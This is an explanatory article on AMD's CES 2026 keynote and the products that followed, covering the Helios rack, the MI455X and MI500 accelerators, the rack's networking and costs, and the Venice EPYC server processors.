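# AMD at CES 2026: the Helios rack, the MI400 and MI500 chips, and what followed

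## What did AMD announce at CES 2026?

AMD (Advanced Micro Devices) is an American company that designs processors for servers, PCs, game consoles and industrial machines. On January 5, 2026, its chair and chief executive, Lisa Su, gave the opening keynote at CES, the annual consumer electronics show in Las Vegas. The talk lasted about two hours and was almost entirely about artificial intelligence. Its centerpiece was Helios, a cabinet of 72 AI chips that work as a single computer, which AMD planned to release later that year.

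Su also introduced the MI440X, an AI chip for companies that run their own servers, described the MI500 chips due in 2027, and presented new PC processors. AMD (2026) called the Helios showing "an early look" in its press release that day. The MI400 family, which includes the chips inside Helios, formally launched only later in the year, at the company's own event, AMD's Advancing AI 2026 (2026). The data center part of the keynote was therefore a progress report with some previews, while the first laptops with the new PC chips were due that same month.

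### What an AI chip does

A large AI model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called parameters. To run the model, a computer multiplies the parameters by numbers that represent the input and adds up the results, billions or trillions of times for each piece of output. A general-purpose processor (CPU) does this slowly because it has relatively few cores, though each is powerful. An accelerator has thousands of small arithmetic units that do the same operation at once. Most accelerators descend from graphics chips, so the industry still calls them GPUs. AMD sells its data-center accelerators under the name Instinct, with model numbers that begin with MI.

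Chip speed is usually measured in FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second. A petaflop is 10^15 FLOPS, an exaflop 10^18, a zettaflop 10^21 and a yottaflop 10^24. A FLOPS figure means little without the number format used. FP64 uses 64 bits for each number and suits physical simulations, where rounding errors accumulate. AI models tolerate much less precise numbers and often run in FP16, FP8 or FP4, although four bits can represent only 16 values. Halving the bits halves the space a model takes up and, on many chips, roughly doubles the arithmetic rate. In June 2025, AMD gave figures for the MI400 generation of 20 petaflops in FP8 and twice that, 40, in FP4, according to CRN's *The Biggest AMD Advancing AI News* (2025). Both are theoretical peak rates.

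An accelerator's speed depends on how quickly it can read a model's parameters from memory, as well as on how quickly it does arithmetic. Accelerators keep the parameters in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor in the same package. The MI355X, AMD's top accelerator at the time of the keynote, has 288 gigabytes of HBM and reads 8 terabytes per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD says Instinct MI400X GPU is 10X faster than MI300X* (2025). It can therefore read its whole memory about 28 times a second. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a simple model needs all its parameters for every token. If such a model filled the memory, it could produce at most about 28 tokens a second for a single user, however fast the arithmetic. Operators get more total output by serving many users at once, because one pass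 through the parameters can produce a token for each of them.

How much each resource matters depends on the job. Training builds a model by adjusting its parameters over huge amounts of data, while inference runs the finished model for users. In a footnote to an energy-efficiency goal, AMD (2025) gave the weights it uses to estimate progress in each. Arithmetic counts for 70% in training and 45% in inference, memory bandwidth for 10% and 32.5%, and the links between accelerators for 20% and 22.5%. AMD chose these weights for its own forecast, so they are a rule of thumb rather than a measurement, but it is uncontroversial that inference depends less on arithmetic and more on memory bandwidth than training does.

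### Why the industry moved from servers to racks

For years the standard building block was a server with eight accelerators, but AI models have grown large enough to strain it. A model with a trillion parameters in FP8 takes up a terabyte of memory, more than three MI355X chips can hold, and the working data for each user's conversation needs additional space. Developers therefore split a model across many accelerators, which must exchange intermediate results repeatedly for every token. These exchanges run over very fast links inside a server but over a much slower network between servers, which leaves the arithmetic units idle while they wait.

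Mixture-of-experts models add to the traffic between accelerators. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them to process each token. This reduces the arithmetic, but operators often spread the experts over dozens of accelerators, so each token has to be sent to the chips that hold the experts it needs. Training takes even more computation. AMD put the work for a typical notable model of 2025 at 10^25 operations and estimated that finishing it in a month would take more than 275 racks of its MI300X accelerators.

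A rack-scale system is a cabinet of servers designed, cooled and networked as one computer. Very fast links, called a scale-up network, join all the accelerators in the rack, so that a model can run across dozens of chips almost as it once ran across eight. A slower scale-out network joins racks into clusters. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, had a rack of 72 accelerators in its 2024 product generation. AMD had no rack of its own design. Cloud providers and server makers were building racks with AMD's chips, but, as Tom's Hardware noted in June 2025, they had to connect the eight-accelerator servers in each rack by Ethernet, with no equivalent of Nvidia's fast NVLink connections.

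### Where AMD stood in January 2026

AMD had serious customers. Meta was using the MI300X, which came out in 2023, to run its Llama 3 and Llama 4 models, and Microsoft was using it to run both its own models and open ones. The MI355X followed in June 2025. AMD said then that seven of the ten largest model builders and AI companies ran production work on Instinct chips, and at CES Su said eight of the top ten did. These counts don't measure volume, since a company that buys a few thousand chips from AMD and a million from Nvidia counts the same as any other.

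AMD's sales are much smaller than Nvidia's. AMD (2026) reported revenue of $34.6 billion for 2025, of which $16.6 billion came from data centers, $14.6 billion from PCs and gaming and $3.5 billion from embedded chips. NVIDIA (2026) reported $193.7 billion from data centers alone for the year to January 25, 2026, almost twelve times AMD's data-center revenue. The gap in accelerators was probably wider, because AMD's data-center revenue includes a large business in server CPUs. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* also puts AMD well behind in computing power. It converts each company's shipments into equivalents of the H100, an older Nvidia accelerator, by peak 8-bit speed. For the last quarter of 2025 it gives Nvidia 2.96 million, Google 976,000 and AMD 226,000.

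AMD bought ZT Systems, a New Jersey company that designed and manufactured servers for the largest cloud providers, because it needed people who knew how to design racks. It announced the deal on August 19, 2024, for $4.9 billion in cash and stock, with up to $400 million of that dependent on later milestones (AMD, 2024). AMD said from the start that it would look for a buyer for ZT's factories. The purchase closed on March 31, 2025, and ZT's design teams joined AMD's data-center division (AMD, 2025). Seven weeks later, AMD agreed to sell the manufacturing business to Sanmina, a contract manufacturer, for $3 billion, including up to $450 million in conditional payments (AMD, 2025).

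AMD completed that sale on October 27, kept the designers and the staff who help customers install systems, and made Sanmina a preferred partner for manufacturing new rack products (AMD, 2025). Going by the headline prices, AMD paid a net total of about $1.9 billion for the staff it kept. Keeping the factories would also have made AMD a competitor of the server makers that buy its chips, which was presumably one reason for the sale.

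### The keynote in order

Su began with demand for AI. According to the transcript, Rev's *AMD at CES 2026* (2026), she said that more than a billion people use AI and that she expects the number to reach five billion. She forecast that the world's AI computing capacity would grow a hundredfold in five years, to more than 10 yottaflops. As support, she said that the computing used to train the leading models had grown more than fourfold a year for a decade, and that the number of tokens models process in inference had grown a hundredfold in two years.

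The next and longest part of the keynote covered the cloud, and in it Su presented Helios. The rack on stage was double the usual width and weighed nearly 7,000 pounds, and Su said it could deliver up to 2.9 exaflops. She held up the rack's MI455X accelerator and the Venice CPU that feeds it data, and said Helios was on track to launch later in the year.

The first guest was Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, which had agreed in October 2025 to buy AMD accelerators. Brockman said that OpenAI had tripled its computing capacity every year for the past couple of years and that its teams still fought over it. He expected the need to grow because AI agents work on a task for minutes or hours, several at a time, while a chatbot answers one question.

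Su then introduced the rest of the MI400 family, which includes the MI440X for eight-accelerator servers that fit into existing data centers and the MI430X for supercomputers and government-backed AI projects. The presentation also covered ROCm, AMD's open software for running AI on its chips, and Amit Jain of the video-generation company Luma AI said that 60% of Luma's inference ran on AMD hardware. Finally, AMD presented the MI500 series, for which it claims up to a thousand times the AI performance of the MI300X.

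In the PC part of the presentation, AMD introduced the Ryzen AI 400 processors and the Ryzen AI Halo, a desktop computer small enough to hold in one hand. Developers can use the Halo to run large models without a cloud service. Ramin Hasani of Liquid AI showed small models that run on a laptop, including an agent that attends a meeting in its user's place. In the gaming part, Fei-Fei Li of World Labs demonstrated software that turns a few phone photos into a 3D scene, using AMD's offices as the example.

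Three executives, from the drug developer Absci, the DNA-sequencing company Illumina and the drugmaker AstraZeneca, then talked about AI in medicine. A segment on "physical AI", meaning AI in machines that move, featured a humanoid robot from the Italian company Generative Bionics. John Couluris of Blue Origin then described the AMD chips in the flight computer for the company's planned Moon lander.

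The keynote ended with a section on science. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, described the Genesis Mission, a federal program that applies AI and supercomputers to research. Two AMD-powered machines at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Lux and Discovery, are part of it. Su pledged $150 million for AI education and gave a $20,000 grant to each of three teenagers who had built a robot that serves drinks.

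### How much of it was new

For the data center, AMD announced less at CES 2026 than the staging suggested. It had previewed Helios on June 12, 2025, and a Tom's Hardware table published that week already listed 72 accelerators, 31 terabytes of memory and 2,900 petaflops, the same figures Su gave seven months later. AMD had also put a static Helios rack on public display on October 14, 2025, at a conference of the Open Compute Project, a group that shares data-center hardware designs (AMD, 2025).

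AMD held a financial analyst day in November 2025. In its summary of the data-center plans, AMD (2025) named the MI455X and MI430X and targeted the third quarter of 2026 for Helios. In the main release, AMD (2025) set the MI500 for 2027 and mentioned a coming PC chip code-named Gorgon, which became the Ryzen AI 400.

| Product | Public before CES | Added at CES |
|---|---|---|
| Helios rack | Main specifications (June 2025), static display (October), target date (November) | A compute tray, one of the drawers that hold the chips, shown on stage |
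| MI455X accelerator | Name and role in Helios | First showing of the chip |
| Venice CPU | Name and role in Helios | First showing of the chip |
| MI430X accelerator | Name, purpose and first supercomputer | Its place in the full MI400 range |
| MI440X accelerator | No announcement | The product itself |
| MI500 series | Launch planned for 2027 | Chip design generation, manufacturing process, memory type, the thousandfold claim |
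| Ryzen AI 400 | Code name | Specifications and shipping dates |
| Ryzen AI Halo | No announcement | The product itself, due in the second quarter of 2026 |

AMD's press release also covered two cheaper versions of its large PC chip (the Ryzen AI Max+ 392 and 388) and the P100 and X100 processors for cars, medical devices and robots.

ServeTheHome's *AMD CES 2026 Keynote Live Coverage* (2026) identified the Ryzen AI 400 as a refresh of the Ryzen AI 300 silicon rather than a new chip. The Decoder's *AMD unveils AI accelerators and laptop chips at CES 2026* (2026) attributed most of the improvement to higher clock speeds and faster memory. The Decoder also noted that Nvidia presented Vera Rubin, the platform Helios would have to compete with, on the same day as AMD's announcements.

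## How is a Helios rack built?

A Helios rack holds 18 compute trays with four MI455X accelerators each. Each accelerator combines 12 processor dies (separate pieces of silicon) with 12 stacks of memory. AMD published most of the engineering detail only in July 2026, when it launched the product.

### The MI455X package

The machines that print chips can expose only about 850 square millimeters of silicon at a time, which limits the size of a single die. AMD gets around this limit by joining many dies in one package. The MI455X has 320 billion transistors, 70% more than the MI355X, according to Su in the Rev transcript. Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026), in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, put the total area of the MI455X's processor dies at 3,470 square millimeters, the most in any package now shipping. They write for SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm that tests AMD's products and often criticizes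 them.

Eight of the dies do the arithmetic. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures AMD's most advanced chips, makes these compute dies on its 2-nanometer process and stacks four of them on each of two larger base dies. The base dies hold cache memory, the HBM4 controllers and the wiring between the compute dies. TSMC joins the two layers by hybrid bonding, which fuses copper pads on one die directly to copper pads on the other. Without solder, the contacts can be much closer together, so more data can cross using less energy.

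The remaining two dies, at opposite ends of the package, handle all of the accelerator's input and output (I/O). TSMC makes the base and I/O dies on a 3-nanometer process because, as Tom's Hardware explained, their circuits don't benefit from the densest technology. The two I/O dies are identical, according to Shan and colleagues. Each has 72 lanes (a lane is a serial connection that sends and receives at the same time), and AMD can set the lanes to different protocols and speeds. One die connects the accelerator to the scale-up network inside the rack, and the other connects it to the CPU and the network cards.

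Small silicon bridges connect the base dies to each other, to the I/O dies and to the memory. TSMC calls this method CoWoS-L, and ServeTheHome noted that AMD had never used it before. Shan and colleagues believe that the MI455X's bridges contain circuits that refresh signals partway across, whereas earlier bridges held only wiring and capacitors. This is a strong inference based on a test chip that TSMC presented at a 2026 conference, which had the same arrangement of base dies, I/O dies and memory stacks as the MI455X.

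Each of the MI455X's 12 memory stacks holds 36 gigabytes, for a total of 432 gigabytes, 50% more than the MI355X. HBM4 doubles the number of data wires per stack, from 1,024 to 2,048. The MI455X's 24,576 wires each carry about 7.6 gigabits per second, for a total of 23.3 terabytes per second. The accelerator can therefore read its entire memory about 54 times a second, compared with 28 for the MI355X. This nearly doubles the maximum tokens per second for a single user, even with a model 50% larger.

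### The CDNA 5 architecture

CDNA 5 is AMD's name for the design of the MI455X's arithmetic units and the caches around them. The chip has 256 of these units, called work group processors, and a top clock speed of 2.4 GHz, according to Chips and Cheese's *AMD’s Instinct MI455X*. AMD gives its peak FP4 rate as 40.26 petaflops, which works out to 65,536 operations per unit per clock cycle. StorageReview's *AMD MI455X and Helios* attributes the fourfold rise in FP4 and FP8 speed over the MI355X, which also had 256 units, entirely to each unit doing more per cycle. Each half of a compute die is built with 17 units, but AMD enables only 16, so it can still sell a die with one faulty unit in each half.

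The 40 petaflops apply only to one format, MXFP4. It gets more range out of four bits by grouping numbers into blocks of 32 and giving each block a shared 8-bit scale. The same 16 four-bit values can then represent tiny numbers in one block and large ones in the next. Including the scale, each number takes up 4.25 bits. Speed falls quickly as precision rises. AMD lists 20.13 petaflops for FP8, 5.03 for FP16 matrix arithmetic and 0.315 for 32-bit arithmetic, which is 1/128 of the MXFP4 rate.

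Much of the redesign is meant to keep these units supplied with data. The MI355X had a small cache on each compute die and a 256-megabyte cache shared by the whole chip. AMD replaced both with a 96-megabyte cache in each base die. The two new caches are smaller in total but deliver 54 terabytes per second, more than twice the rate of the HBM4 memory. One read can also supply several work group processors at once, which helps because many units usually need the same model parameters. Another circuit, the Tensor Data Mover, copies blocks of numbers from memory into a unit's local storage while the unit calculates with the previous block.

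The MI455X also runs threads (parallel streams of instructions) in groups of 32, while the MI355X used groups of 64. Smaller groups waste less time when some threads take a different branch of a program from the rest. Nvidia's chips use groups of 32 too, and Shan and colleagues see much of CDNA 5 as a move toward the design of Nvidia's Hopper generation. In the short run, AMD's programmers have more work to do because the new chip has a different instruction set and needs its own versions of the most heavily tuned code.

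### The compute tray

A compute tray is a server built as a wide, flat drawer, 48 millimeters high and weighing about 170 pounds (77 kilograms). Besides the four accelerators, AMD's reference design has one Venice CPU, a terabyte of ordinary DDR5 memory and slots for five solid-state drives. The CPU prepares data and coordinates the accelerators. It connects to each accelerator over a link that carries 256 gigabytes per second, counting both directions, and can read the accelerator's memory over that link without first copying the contents into its own memory.

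In the Rev transcript of her CES talk, Su says a Helios rack has more than 4,600 CPU cores, or 18 CPUs with 256 cores each. AMD's reference tray instead uses a 96-core version of Venice, which gives the rack 1,728 cores. AMD prefers this version because its cores run at up to 5 GHz, and a few fast cores keep the accelerators busier than many slow ones. StorageReview reports that customers can still fit the 256-core version, since both use the same socket.

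The tray has no fans. Liquid flows over the hot parts and carries the heat away through pipes at the back, where power and the network cables also connect. These all connect automatically when a technician slides the tray in, which takes about 265 pounds of force, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios Architecture Deep Dive* (2026). A technician can replace one tray while the others keep running, without draining the coolant.

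### The rack

The 18 compute trays sit in two groups of nine, with six switch trays between them. The cabinet follows Open Rack Wide, a standard that Meta and AMD developed through the Open Compute Project, and Helios is the first product to use it. The cabinet is 1.2 meters wide and 1.3 meters deep, with room for 44 drawers the height of a compute tray. Power supplies and management equipment take up much of the remaining space.

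AMD says it made Helios twice as wide as an ordinary rack to lower its weight density and make it easier to service. The rack weighs nearly 7,000 pounds, or about 3.2 metric tons, which puts around two tons on each square meter of floor it covers. The same equipment in a cabinet half as wide would double that load. The wider rack takes up more floor space, however, so comparing computing power per rack favors Helios over a rack of ordinary width.

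The rack draws 225 to 245 kilowatts depending on the workload, according to StorageReview. Schneider Electric's *10.4 MW Greenfield / 6.2 MW Retrofit* (2026), a data-center design for Helios, allows up to 246 kilowatts per rack. The power reaches the trays at 50 volts, so the copper bar that distributes it carries up to about 4,900 amperes and needs its own liquid cooling.

AMD says the liquid coolant removes roughly 89% of the rack's heat. The other 11% or so, up to 27 kilowatts, goes into the room's air, so a building for Helios needs air conditioning as well as liquid cooling. StorageReview reports that the coolant flows at 385 liters a minute. At that rate, it would warm by about 8 °C on its way through the rack if it behaved like plain water.

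### How 72 accelerators share one network

Helios sends all traffic between its 72 accelerators through 12 switches, two in each switch tray. AMD's older servers linked each of their eight accelerators directly to the other seven. With 72 accelerators, that design would need 71 links per accelerator and 2,556 in the rack, and any single pair could use only a small part of the total bandwidth.

Each accelerator has 72 lanes on its I/O die for the scale-up network, and each lane carries 200 gigabits per second in each direction. Together they carry 14.4 terabits (1.8 terabytes) per second each way, or 3.6 terabytes per second in total. AMD pairs the lanes into 36 links and runs three links from every accelerator to every switch. Any accelerator can therefore reach any other through a single switch, wherever the two sit in the rack, so software that spreads a model over the rack doesn't have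 to keep related parts close together.

UALink, an open standard for connecting accelerators, defines how one accelerator reads and writes another's memory. UALink over Ethernet (UALoE) carries these reads and writes in Ethernet frames, the standard format for data on a local network. When an accelerator needs data from another's memory, its hardware splits the request into pieces and distributes them over the available links. At each link, a small circuit puts its piece in a frame addressed to the other accelerator. The switch looks up the address in a fixed table and forwards the frame. At the other end, another circuit unpacks the request, reads the memory and returns the data in the same way. If a receiver is running out of buffer space, it signals the sender to pause, which avoids most lost frames.

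AMD describes the rack's memory as a single pool of 31 terabytes. Each accelerator can address all of it, but reads its own 432 gigabytes at 23.3 terabytes per second and the rest at no more than 1.8 terabytes per second, about 13 times slower. Developers therefore still have to plan where to put data, although the slowdown is much smaller than it is between separate servers.

The 12 switches also make the network tolerant of faults. AMD says an accelerator loses about 3% (1/36) of its scale-up bandwidth when one link fails, 8% (1/12) when a switch fails and 17% (1/6) when a switch tray fails. In each case the traffic takes the remaining routes and the job continues. When a compute tray fails, however, part of the model's working state is lost, and the job has to restart from its last saved copy. Operators can limit the damage by dividing the rack into isolated groups of trays, which AMD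 calls virtual pods, so that a failed tray stops only the jobs in its own pod.

### Why the switches come from Broadcom

AMD designed the accelerators, CPUs and network cards in Helios but not the scale-up switches. For those, it uses the Tomahawk 6, an Ethernet switch chip that Broadcom sells to any buyer. AMD chose it mainly because switches that handle UALink directly were not ready, as ServeTheHome explains. AMD needed a chip with hundreds of 200-gigabit lanes, and Shan and colleagues say Broadcom was the only company selling one.

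The switch chip has 512 lanes, but 72 accelerators with six lanes each use only 432, so almost 16% of every switch sits idle. Using another company's chip also ties AMD's schedule to that company, and when a link has a fault, engineers from both have to work out whose part caused it. But Ethernet switches are a mature product, and other manufacturers can adapt the design. Tom's Hardware reported that the server maker HPE planned a version with its own Juniper switch, which it developed with Broadcom.

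It is less clear whether Ethernet slows the rack down. Tom's Hardware's *AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover, initial systems use UALink-over-Ethernet interconnects* (2026) warned that it might in work that depends heavily on the connections, and said versions with native UALink would follow. Any slowdown probably comes from a slightly longer delay per request and from the part of each frame that carries addressing instead of data, since raw bandwidth is not the problem. AMD tried to keep both small by using circuits that handle only memory requests over short distances and are therefore much simpler than a full network card.

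### Retimers and cables

All the scale-up links are copper, which is cheaper than optical fiber and uses less power. Each lane needs one pair of wires to send and another to receive, for a total of 10,368 pairs in the rack. The pairs run most of their length through four large cable cartridges at the back. Each switch tray connects to 1,728 pairs at once, and pushing it in takes about 690 pounds of force, which technicians apply with long levers.

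At 200 gigabits per second, a signal fades quickly in copper. AMD put the switch trays in the middle of the rack to keep the cables short, but Helios still needs retimers, chips that receive a weakened signal, recover the bits and retransmit them. Shan and colleagues count more than 550 retimers per rack, all made by Broadcom and placed in the switch trays, and say that up to 85% of the links need one. The two figures are consistent if each retimer serves eight lanes, since 85% of the rack's 5,184 lanes divided by eight is 551. Shan and colleagues attribute the need for retimers to the transmitters and receivers in AMD's I/O die, which may be weaker because AMD designed them to handle so many protocols. Nvidia's comparable rack uses no retimers in its cable backplane.

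Inside the trays, AMD also sends the fastest signals through flyover cables, thin cables that run above the circuit board, because signals fade more in the board's copper tracks. In a compute tray, up to 12 of these cables connect the accelerators to the network cards, sharing a cramped space with the coolant tubes and power cables. In the switch trays, flyover cables run from the rear connectors to the switch chips.

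SemiAnalysis estimates that the backplane costs $44,352 per rack and the flyover cables $24,576, for a total of $68,928. The retimers cost extra and also add to the rack's power use. At an assumed 10 watts each, 550 of them would draw 5.5 kilowatts, or about 2% of the rack's power. Labor costs are harder to measure. Workers can damage any flyover cable or seat it badly, and engineers have to tune the retimers when they first start a rack, which Shan and colleagues call very tedious.

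AMD says retimers give the links a margin against manufacturing variation, temperature and age, and that flyover cables improve signal quality, production yield and long-term reliability. The case for retimers is reasonable, because a rack with thousands of links needs links that work in less than ideal conditions. The claim that flyover cables improve yield is harder to accept, because Nvidia had trouble with such cables in its earlier racks and removed them from the compute trays of its next generation. According to SemiAnalysis, it was by then too late for AMD to do the same.

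### The scale-out network

Racks exchange data over a separate Ethernet network. Each accelerator reaches it through its own AMD Vulcano NICs, which carry 800 gigabits per second in each direction. The NICs connect directly to the accelerator, so traffic between racks doesn't pass through the CPU.

An accelerator can have two or three Vulcano NICs, depending on how they connect. Over PCIe, the usual connection inside a server, each NIC needs 16 lanes at 64 gigabits per second each, and the accelerator has enough lanes for two. UALink runs at 128 gigabits per second per lane over these short distances, so each NIC needs only eight lanes and a third fits. Customers who prefer another supplier's NICs can order trays with standard card slots, which ServeTheHome saw at the launch.

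It is hard to spread traffic evenly across all the paths in a large cluster. An ordinary Ethernet network assigns each flow of data to one path, more or less at random, and keeps it there. This works well with thousands of small flows, which average out, but AI training produces a few enormous flows at the same moment. If eight such flows pick at random among eight equal paths, the chance that each gets its own path is only about 0.24%. Otherwise, at least two flows share a path while another path goes unused. Because the accelerators train in step, they must all wait for the slowest transfer.

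Vulcano avoids this by spraying successive packets of the same flow over different paths, so even one huge flow spreads across the network. The packets then arrive out of order. Older versions of this kind of network handle that badly, because the sender repeats a missing packet and everything after it. The receiving Vulcano instead writes each packet straight to its proper place in the accelerator's memory, requests only the lost ones again, and reports the message complete once all of it has arrived. The sending NIC also monitors each path and shifts traffic away from those that are filling up, because spraying without monitoring would just move the congestion around.

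Each 800-gigabit port can also split into four 200-gigabit ports, which allows much larger clusters. Shan and colleagues describe an example with about 131,000 accelerators, or 1,820 racks. With two NICs, each accelerator has eight 200-gigabit links, each going to a separate network called a plane. A Tomahawk 6 switch has 512 ports at that speed. In the lower layer of a plane, each switch uses 256 ports for accelerators and 256 for the upper layer, so 512 lower switches can serve 131,072 accelerators, and 256 upper switches connect the lower ones. The eight planes need 6,144 switches in total. At 800 gigabits, the same chip has only 128 ports, so two layers could connect just 8,192 accelerators. SemiAnalysis estimates that this network costs about $8,000 per accelerator, or $576,000 per Helios rack.

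A third network brings in user requests and connects the rack to storage. Each tray connects to it through one 400-gigabit card, called Salina, whose own processors take over encryption, firewalls and similar tasks from the CPU. According to StorageReview, Salina can also move the working data of long conversations to ordinary memory or drives when the HBM4 is full and bring it back later, so the accelerators don't have to recompute it.

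### Where the rack's totals come from

AMD's figures for the whole rack are the figures for one accelerator multiplied by 72.

| AMD's figure for the rack | How it arises |
|---|---|
| 31 TB of HBM4 | 72 × 432 GB = 31.1 TB |
| 1.7 PB/s of memory bandwidth | 72 × 23.3 TB/s = 1,678 TB/s |
| 2.9 exaflops in FP4 | 72 × 40.26 petaflops = 2,899 petaflops |
| 1.4 exaflops in FP8 | 72 × 20.13 petaflops = 1,449 petaflops |
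| 260 TB/s of scale-up bandwidth | 72 × 3.6 TB/s = 259 TB/s, both directions |
| 43 TB/s of scale-out bandwidth | 72 × 3 NICs × 0.2 TB/s = 43.2 TB/s, both directions |

The arithmetic is correct, but AMD's figure of 43 terabytes per second counts traffic in both directions and assumes three Vulcano NICs per accelerator. AMD's brochure states both conditions and qualifies the figure with "up to". Each Vulcano carries 800 gigabits, or 0.1 terabytes, per second in each direction, so a rack with three per accelerator can send 21.6 terabytes per second.

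Shan and colleagues expect most buyers to fit two NICs per accelerator, which would let the rack send 14.4 terabytes per second, or 28.8 by AMD's way of counting. StorageReview, however, says Helios ships with three. A buyer who needs the 43 terabytes per second should check that the order includes three. An accelerator has six times as much bandwidth inside the rack as it has to the outside with three NICs, and nine times as much with two.

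### What changed after CES

Memory bandwidth was the only main specification that changed much between AMD's first preview in June 2025 and the launch. AMD had promised 19.6 terabytes per second for each MI455X, and Tom's Hardware gave 1.4 petabytes per second for the rack at CES. By July 2026 the figures were 23.3 terabytes per second and 1.7 petabytes per second. The number of memory stacks and wires stayed the same, so AMD must have raised the speed of each wire, from about 6.4 to 7.6 gigabits per second. The gain is 19% based on the figures for a single accelerator, while ServeTheHome's figure of about 21% matches the rounded rack totals. The extra bandwidth should help inference most.

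AMD dropped a second tier of memory that was in its earlier plans. Each accelerator would have had up to a terabyte of LPDDR, the low-power memory common in phones and laptops, in addition to its faster HBM4. Shan and colleagues think AMD dropped it because of a shortage of memory chips. The LPDDR would have added up to 72 terabytes to a rack, while the CPUs in the reference design have 18 terabytes of DDR5 between them. Models can run without the extra tier, but it would have been a convenient place for the working data of long conversations. Without it, AMD has to rely more on the CPUs' memory and on Salina.

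Some racks will also use non-standard accelerators. Most of Meta's orders are for a custom version with half the compute dies and memory stacks, and fewer layers in each stack, according to SemiAnalysis. Meta intends it for recommendation systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that people see. In November 2026, AMD added the MI450X, which has less memory than the MI455X but gives a Helios rack the same throughput (Peddie, 2026, *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios*).

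### What a rack costs

Helios has no public list price. Mujtaba (2026), in *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse*, gives a price of $5 million to $5.5 million, or roughly $69,000 to $76,000 per accelerator, including its share of the rest of the rack. Digital Citizen's *AMD Helios AI Racks Could Cost Up to $5.5 Million* describes the same range as an industry estimate and cautions that the real price depends on volume, configuration and negotiation. In October 2025, TechRadar (2025) valued the reference rack on display at roughly $3 million. These estimates differ too much to establish more than the order of magnitude. At $5 million, the $68,928 of backplane and flyover cables would be about 1.4% of the price, so any trouble they cause AMD comes more from assembly than from the cost of the parts.

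## What does the Venice processor do?

Venice is the sixth generation of EPYC, AMD's line of server CPUs. It is used in Helios, and AMD also sells it for servers without accelerators. AMD launched the chips on July 23, 2026, as the EPYC 9006 series. They use a new core design called Zen 6. Killian (2026) points out in *AMD Announces EPYC 9006 CPUs, Instinct MI400X GPUs, And More* that Zen 6 is the first Zen design to reach servers before PCs.

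### What a CPU does beside accelerators

When someone sends a question to a language model, a CPU called the host receives it, splits the text into tokens, groups it with other people's requests and starts the right programs on the accelerators. It then turns the output tokens back into text. This takes little arithmetic, but the accelerators sit idle whenever the CPU is late, and they cost far more than the CPU. Many of these steps must also happen one after another, which is why AMD prefers fast cores to many cores in Helios.

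AI agents create a second kind of work for CPUs. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The model, running on accelerators, picks a file to read, and a CPU opens the file and returns its text. The model then writes a change, and a CPU compiles the program, runs the tests and returns any error messages. The agent may repeat this loop many times. In a white paper on Venice, AMD (2026) also lists document searches, database queries, permission checks and encryption among the jobs that agents give CPUs. Operators usually run an agent's code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that they can delete afterwards, because the code may be faulty or harmful.

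Sandbox servers need a different kind of CPU from hosts. The code that agents write tends to have many branches and often stalls while waiting for data, so the number of threads a chip can run matters more than the speed of each thread. Every Venice core can run two threads, and when one stalls, the other uses the core. According to Itdaily's *AMD Epyc Venice*, AMD says this improves performance on such code by 30% to 50%.

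### The EPYC 9006 series

At CES, Su described Venice as a 2-nanometer chip with up to 256 Zen 6 cores and twice the memory and accelerator bandwidth of its predecessor, Turin. The finished product matches that description, although no single model has both the most cores and the fastest cores.

AMD makes two versions of the core. The standard Zen 6 runs at up to 5 GHz, and each die holds 12 of them with 48 megabytes of L3 cache, which the cores share. The dense version, Zen 6c, is smaller and slower and uses less power, so AMD fits 32 on a die with 128 megabytes of cache. Eight Zen 6c dies make a 256-core chip with 1 gigabyte of cache, and eight standard dies make a 96-core chip with 384 megabytes. Both versions have 4 megabytes per core, while Turin's dense cores had 2. After CES, Mujtaba, in *AMD CEO Shows Off Worlds First 2nm Chips*, expected a 192-core model with standard cores, but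 xpu.pub's *AMD Scales Epyc 9006 “Venice” to 256 Cores* puts the limit for standard cores at 96.

Whether Venice doubles Turin's memory bandwidth depends on which memory a customer buys. Venice has 16 memory channels, up from Turin's 12. With ordinary DDR5 modules, as in Helios, Venice's bandwidth is 1,024 gigabytes per second, 1.7 times Turin's 614. It reaches 1,638, or 2.7 times Turin's, only with MRDIMMs, modules that alternate between two sets of memory chips so that the connection to the CPU can run faster.

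AMD lists the 256-core EPYC 9996 at $14,904 each in orders of 1,000. The table compares it with some other models. SP7 and SP8 are the two sockets, and SP8 chips have half as many memory channels as SP7 chips.

| Model | Socket | Cores | Top clock | L3 cache | Power | PCIe 6 lanes | List price | Price per core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9996 | SP7 | 256 | 4.1 GHz | 1,024 MB | 600 W | 96 | $14,904 | $58 |
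| 9966 | SP7 | 192 | 4.0 GHz | 768 MB | 600 W | 96 | $14,079 | $73 |
| 9756 | SP7 | 128 | 4.0 GHz | 512 MB | 500 W | 128 | $12,498 | $98 |
| 9686F | SP7 | 96 | 5.0 GHz | 384 MB | 500 W | 128 | $11,434 | $119 |
| 9746 | SP8 | 128 | 4.0 GHz | 512 MB | 400 W | 128 | $11,679 | $91 |
| 9256 | SP8 | 24 | 4.5 GHz | 96 MB | 190 W | 128 | $2,501 | $104 |

AMD charges about twice as much per core for the 9686F as for the 9996, because buyers of host processors pay for speed. Helios has its own version, the 9G76, according to StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice*. The 9G76 also has 96 cores, but its top clock is 4.8 GHz, slightly below the 5 GHz that AMD usually quotes for its host CPUs.

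The SP7 models were in production at the launch, and server makers planned to ship systems with them in the fourth quarter of 2026. The SP8 models follow in the first half of 2027. AMD plans two more variants for the second half of that year. Venice-X stacks extra cache on the 96-core chip, for a total of 1,152 megabytes, which helps simulations and large databases. Verano is a 72-core host processor for AMD's next rack and uses LPDDR5X, a low-power type of memory.

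### How much faster Venice is

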